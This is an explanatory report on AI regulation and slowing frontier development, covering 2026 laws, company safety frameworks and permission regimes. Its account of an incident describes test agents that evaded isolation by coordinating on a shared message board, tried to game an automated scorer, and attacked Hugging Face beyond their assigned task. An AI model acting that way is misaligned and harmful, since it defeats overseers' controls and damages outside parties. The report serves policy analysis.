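# Stronger regulation and slower AI development as ways to reduce catastrophic risk

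## What stronger regulation and slower development mean

Governments, AI companies and researchers are debating two ways to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Stronger regulation means binding rules on how developers train, test, secure and release their most capable systems. Slower development means deliberately limiting how fast those systems gain new abilities, so that safety research and public oversight have time to catch up. Most detailed proposals include some of both, so the two are easy to confuse, but they rest on different ideas about where the danger comes from. People who think AI is dangerous mainly when careless companies build it will want rules that require care, while people who think even careful companies don't yet understand what they are building will want development to slow down.

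### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The frontier advances, so if a law sets a fixed capability level, more and more developers will cross that level as the technology spreads, including many who are far behind the frontier.

*Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. A company splits its compute between serving customers and developing the next models. Compute matters to policy because, unlike ideas, it can be measured by counting chips and metering power. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that a government could halt frontier training by requiring companies to spend all their compute on outside customers.

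*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without any public release. A company might have a new model write code, run experiments or help train its successor for months while the public can use only older models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) singles out this stage for concern because an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) could sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorised copy of itself on the developer's servers.

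*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, such as loss of human control over AI or an AI-aided attack that kills large numbers of people. Some writers focus on existential risk, a narrower category that covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

*Recursive self-improvement* happens when AI systems speed up the research that produces their more capable successors, which then speed it up further. In the weaker sense of the term, AI makes human researchers faster but they stay in charge. In the stronger sense, often called "full" recursive self-improvement, a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Developers report that the weaker kind has begun. Many of the proposed speed limits are meant to prevent the stronger kind.

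### Rules about how, and rules about how fast

Rules about how developers build AI can require them to test for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, protect models from theft, and allow outside checks. Rules about how fast they build it restrict timing or resources, for instance by capping the share of compute that a company may spend on research.

Stronger regulation and slower development overlap. Suppose a law requires developers to pass a six-week safety test before they release a model. The law doesn't directly limit the pace of development, but it delays every release by up to six weeks, and a model that fails is delayed until it is fixed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counted such requirements as a form of slowing down for this reason. An enforced delay is also a regulation, with the usual problems of one. The government has to define which models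 the delay covers, check that companies comply, and punish those that don't.

How much a required test slows AI development depends on when the company must run it. If the law requires a six-week test only before public release, customers wait six weeks, but the company can keep using the model internally and train the next one in the meantime, so its own research doesn't slow at all. If the law requires the test before internal use, the research is delayed by six weeks too. A modest rule that applies before internal use may therefore slow development much more than a strict-looking one that applies only before release.

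Either policy can also exist without the other. A legal duty to publish a safety report is regulation, but it causes almost no delay. Development can slow without regulation when a company chooses to wait. Anthropic is adopting an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). No law requires this wait, so the company can drop it whenever it likes.

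The AI Futures Project prefers a hybrid approach, if a government can carry it out competently. The government would cap the estimated risk that each company creates and let the company decide how to stay under the cap. A developer with good evidence of safety could continue quickly, while one without it would have to slow down or pay for better safeguards. On this view, the pace of progress is only a rough proxy for risk, which is what people care about. The approach requires someone to estimate the risk correctly, under pressure from companies that want a low estimate.

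### Pause, pacing, conditional stop and ban

"Slow down AI" covers at least four different requests, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

A *pause* is a temporary stop to improving frontier capabilities. Customers can still use existing models. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that would let training resume.

*Pacing* means deliberately controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under pacing, companies take enough time to align their models (make them reliably behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

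A *conditional stop* halts work until somebody shows that a condition holds, usually that the system is safe. Grace included this among the meanings of slowing down, and pointed out that the halt might turn out to be permanent for systems that are unsafe by nature. A *permanent ban* has no condition for lifting it, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks no future evidence could make the technology acceptable.

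Many things people call bans are really conditional stops. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described an open letter of late 2025, which it said 50,000 people had signed, as a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. The letter asked for a prohibition that could end once there was broad scientific agreement that the work was safe and strong public support for it, though those conditions may be very hard to meet.

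Conditional stops also differ in whether work continues by default. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Under this condition, work continues until Anthropic judges that there is enough evidence of danger, whereas in Grace's version it waits for evidence of safety.

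### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Two developments in the summer of 2026 moved this debate from essays into company policy. The first was a security incident at OpenAI.

In July OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a makeshift message board on a shared internal service, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

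The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents joined the attack even though they had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. Some also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group.

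OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds the company's account. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what it meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", locked the model away and delayed some of its largest training runs.

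METR's account has its own limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's report largely matches METR's account, though, so the broad facts don't seem to be in dispute.

The incident's implications are less obvious. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei acknowledged this, but feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast assumes that capabilities grow while the misbehaviour stays as bad as it was. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lead sponsors of three state AI laws, also calls the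 same kind of behaviour a warning shot, and connects it to regulation and the question of how to protect the public.

Taken alone, the incident is probably better evidence for rules about how companies work than for slowing them down. The failures involved isolation, monitoring and internal communication, all of which a company can fix without delaying its next model. Rules that apply only at public release would miss incidents like this one, because the model was never going to be released. Arguing from the incident to a slowdown requires the further premise that capabilities are now growing too fast for the fixes to keep up.

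Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, compute and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's summary of the results, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), says Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Growth in compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

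The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers can't check the most important finding.

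AI development can speed up while current models still pose little catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The concern is about future development and how much warning people will get. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had cautioned that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

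### From the 2023 letter to the five principles

The idea of slowing AI development reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause never happened. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say how to use the extra months. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling models that could. He now calls current models an almost endless gold mine for that research.

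Anthropic's CEO changed his requests during 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted regulation in the form of mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

Then, on 28 July, staff of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together don't yet exist. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 names on the first day and stressed that the signatories wanted the option to exist in case it became necessary, and were not asking anyone to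 stop. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 names. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Some signatories wanted more than the letter asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it.

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and argued that the slowdown should start now. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

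The second part came on 30 November. Amodei noted that a White House accord had since recommended similar steps to the whole industry, and he outlined legislation built on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three mostly concern how companies build AI and the last two how fast they build it, so the outline combines stronger regulation and slower development in a single bill. On the same day, Lotz reported, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training its next model (the first and longest stage of training) until at least January, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Congress had passed little AI legislation by then. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic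 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though the White House might still be unreceptive to any bill.

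## What laws and company commitments require now

Frontier AI companies already face laws in the European Union, California and China, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these laws require a company to document how it handles risk and report to somebody. The European and Chinese laws also let an authority keep a model away from the public. No regime limits how fast a company may train its next model. Congress may pass its own law on frontier AI in 2027.

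### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and places its heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". A model falls in that class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level frontier models passed several years ago. The rules apply regardless of where the developer has its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in scope, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

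The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and most of the detail is in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies can choose to sign to show that they comply. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company can satisfy the Code's three chapters in some other way.

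The Code's safety chapter contains something close to a conditional stop. A signatory must define in advance how much systemic risk it would accept, and it may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company sets the level and judges the risk itself, but it must explain its reasoning to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

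The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for a Chinese business news site, writes that it can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain the access needed to do so, order corrective measures, and impose fines. Corrective measures include withdrawing a model from the market. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The Commission can't order a company to train more slowly, but the risk of losing European customers gives companies a reason not to rush a release.

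So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission had by late November asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

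The Commission may struggle to catch a problem early. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

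The Act may also give the Commission no authority over a model that a company uses only internally, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The research model that drove the Hugging Face attack was one of these internal models. The Code narrows this gap for companies that have signed it, because it covers development and use as well as release, but a company that only wants to speed up its own research still faces less risk of EU enforcement than one that wants to sell a product.

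An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, or until August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, but most of its duties fall only on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a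 few dangers, such as a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The state therefore gets information about internal use that the EU partly lacks, though only through the company's own summary. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

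Whether the Hugging Face attack would count as a critical safety incident is debatable. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A company's lawyers could probably argue either way, which is a weakness in a reporting duty.

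Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By comparison, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, but a public finding that a company had broken its own safety promises might.

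The law lets each company decide what to promise. The company must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but it chooses them and may change them if it publishes the change with a reason. A developer that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Vague wording makes a violation even harder to prove.

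The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was originally stronger than California's law. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, much sooner than in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and report each year. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state has given an official the power to delay a model because it is dangerous.

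### China

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover anyone who offers text, images or other AI-generated content to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most public chatbots, the provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so filing works much like applying for a licence.

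For the assessment, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. These requirements come from a 2024 technical document that China has since made a national standard. The questions deal mostly with political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, so a model could pass even if it were very good at writing malicious code or evading its developer's control.

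The regulator can order a provider to correct a violation and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Fines come from other laws, mainly those on cybersecurity and data. The measures exclude research and internal use that doesn't reach the Chinese public, so a company can train and use a powerful model internally without this assessment. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks but gives developers no detailed duties on loss of control. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it.

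China makes companies wait for government acceptance before release, which is a stricter requirement than any in California or New York, but the authorities created it mainly to control content. Because the process already exists, China could add tests for dangerous capabilities much more quickly than a government that has to set one up first.

### The White House accord

The main US federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up.

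In the first layer, the company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both during training and after release, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks this again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

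The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

As written, the accord covers a model's abilities and alignment during training. The EU Act covers that stage only in part, and the Chinese measures mainly regulate the data used in it. The accord's second and third layers also address some of the failures of monitoring and internal communication behind the Hugging Face attack. But none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop or wait, so a company could train as fast as it liked and still have an auditor confirm that every control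 was working as designed.

### The companies' own safety frameworks

Any promise a company has made to stop at some point should be in its safety framework, the document that explains how it will recognise and handle dangerous capabilities. At or around an international summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and several more joined them later. Twelve had published frameworks when Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed them in December 2025.

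Researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: how the company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is in charge. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and gave a firm promise ("we will") more credit than a loose one ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

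The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One criterion asked whether the company had a clear policy to put development on hold if it couldn't get its safeguards up to the required level. Nobody scored above 50%. Four companies reached that mark, and each left itself some room:

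- OpenAI committed to halting further development at its "critical" capability level, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, with weaker language about models it had already released.
- Meta committed to stopping if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible. A model that was no worse than a rival's might not count.
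- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Most of the other eight scored 25% or below. The frameworks were often unclear about who would make the final decision. OpenAI and Anthropic also included clauses that let them judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk. That reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

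OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement illustrates how much acceleration a pause commitment can allow. One of its measures would be met if a generation's worth of model improvement took a fifth of the time it did in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn was roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. The comparison is loose because the figures concern different companies and use different baselines, but progress could become much faster than it is today without meeting OpenAI's test.

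These scores measure what companies had written, not what they did, so a careless company with a long document could score higher than a careful one with a short document. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report that its framework had promised. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other rankings differ a good deal. The project AI Lab Watch, which counts more than written commitments, gave Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave it 21%. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic is a third of the way to being safe. The findings about particular promises are more reliable than the totals, because the study quotes the wording behind each score.

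Amodei argues that voluntary commitments work through a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it, partly because job candidates start asking for it. Twelve companies have frameworks, which gives the idea some support. But if good practices spread readily, the typical framework should score close to one that combined the best available practice on each point. The typical score was 18%, and the combined score was 54%. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Companies may need more time to copy one another, but this evidence suggests that competition had spread the publication of frameworks much more than the good practices in them.

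Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most important example for slowing down. The study assessed the May 2025 version, which contained the commitment to pause training. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a third version that dropped the unilateral promise to hold back if safeguards weren't ready, because it thought stopping alone while rivals continued would do little good. Anthropic has since delayed a training run anyway, so a company may slow down without having promised to, but outsiders can't count on it.

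The accord and the frameworks complement each other better on governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Internal checking and board oversight are two of the accord's four layers, and if the signatories carry them out, they will fill a gap in their own frameworks.

### Federal bills after the November elections

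No federal statute requires frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risk, and any bill this Congress hasn't passed lapses in early January. The main dispute has been over how much a federal law should limit the states' power to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

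Members of Congress have since tried to offer national safety rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a House draft that would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors also want it to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

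A Senate draft from September would do more to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and to let the government block unsafe models. This draft too would override state laws. That could be a good trade for someone worried about catastrophe, since neither California nor New York has the power to block models. But if negotiators later weakened the blocking power and kept the override, the country could end up with weaker protections than it has now.

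The White House has proposed replacing state AI laws with federal standards and creating no new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The administration has also taken some steps on security. AGORA's entry on *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* records an order for classified benchmarking of AI models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

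Mills also reported that in June the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The account comes from a small news site and deserves some caution. If it is right, the government can already restrict the export of frontier models, though export licences wouldn't slow training in the United States.

After the November elections, Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes their plans. Trahan intends to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law that clarifies when companies are liable for what their AI systems do. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency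 to police AI developers. The likely Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, listed electricity prices among his priorities, so frontier safety will compete with data centres for attention. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that senators were still debating how best to move quickly on AI.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and McQue (2026) expected stiff opposition from the administration in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year. One policy analyst told Reuters that a crisis might build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and thought legislation was much more likely than people expected. In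 the meantime, committee chairs can call AI executives to testify under oath without the president's signature.

In the table below, a "standard" means a required level of safety, as opposed to a duty to describe one's own.

| Regime | Disclosure | Standard | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, mostly to the AI Office | Yes, but the company defines acceptable risk | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model; no limit on training |
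| California, SB 53 | Yes, to the public and the state | No; the company must follow its own framework | No power to delay |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, to the public and the state | No | No power to delay |
| China, generative AI measures | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, mainly for content | Regulator can hold up or suspend a public service |
| White House accord | Reports to auditors and the board | Controls must exist and work; no risk level | None |
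| Company frameworks | Yes, to the public | The company sets and can change it | Some promise to pause, with exceptions |
| Senate draft of September 2026 (not law) | Not reported | Duty of care | Government could block a model |

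## Testing, permission and liability

The Senate draft would let officials block an unsafe model before it causes harm, and its duty of care would typically give people grounds to sue a careless company afterwards. Blocking works only if officials can recognise a dangerous model in time. Lawsuits deter a company only if it expects to be sued and to have to pay for the damage.

### The steps of a permission regime

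The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) goes through the steps in unusual detail. Anthropic would have to follow these rules and may prefer ones it can meet more easily than its rivals, so its choices deserve some suspicion.

The rules would apply to a company that develops models with more than 10²⁵ training calculations, if it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that sells nothing and uses its models only for research. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. If they do, a threshold based on what a model can do might make more sense.

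A covered company would test its models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. At least every six months, it would publish a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards. The report would cover the models the company sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Amodei's November outline is stricter about timing. According to Stanton, he wants a risk assessment every time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally.

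An outside evaluator would then check the company's work. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator must have no financial interest in the company. It would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. It would publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. A company that can choose its evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one, so Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. In Amodei's outline, government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. OpenAI also supports public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single company should decide the pace of innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government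 testers might be faster than a new industry of private assessors.

Next comes the decision. Anthropic lists four grounds on which an agency could act:

- The company hasn't completed and published the required reports.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- The company's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

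In one version of the framework, the agency could act only on these grounds, not on its own view of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but if the company and its evaluator both missed a danger, an official who noticed it could do nothing. Amodei's outline seems to allow officials more judgement. The government could block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", as long as it followed a defined administrative process.

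A regulator can also allow a model under conditions. Anthropic already does something similar voluntarily. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A permission regime could make such arrangements compulsory.

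If a company broke the rules, the agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to win these remedies in court, with emergency orders that lapse unless a judge upholds them. The company could challenge a decision through a fast-tracked review. Withdrawing a model is practical when it runs on the company's own servers, where the company can switch it off, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) people have already downloaded.

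In June, export controls on Anthropic's models led the company to withdraw them without most of these steps. Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 just after releasing them, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government to the weakness in their safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5 returned in July.

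The government has since made its role more regular but hardly more open. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and it was still unclear which models it covered. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would add independent assessment and public criteria for choosing which partners get early access to models. If these accounts are right, Congress would mostly be deciding whether a power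 the government already uses should have published rules and a right of appeal.

### Permission before training, internal use or release

Amodei's outline would let the government intervene at three stages. At each later stage, the government would have better evidence, but more harm could already have occurred.

| Permission needed before | Evidence available | Dangers it can catch | Dangers it can miss |
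|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Forecasts, security checks, tests of earlier models | A company starting to build a model that it can't secure or control | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Internal deployment | Tests of the new model | Sabotage, escape, use of the model to speed up AI research | Theft or misbehaviour during training and testing |
| Release | The same tests, plus experience from internal use | Customers using the model for hacking or weapons | Anything that happens inside the company first |

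Before training there is no model to test, so officials would have to judge the company's plan, its security and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. This is the only stage at which they can prevent a dangerous model from being created, which matters if the main worry is that the model will be stolen. But the forecast may be wrong. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should have a contingency plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected.

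Permission before internal deployment is the most important of the three for loss of control and automated research, because both can happen when a model has no customers. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and a company would need to run tests like this one to get permission. Anthropic also had incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. A regulator would therefore need to check that a test environment is secure before anyone tests a dangerous ability inside it.

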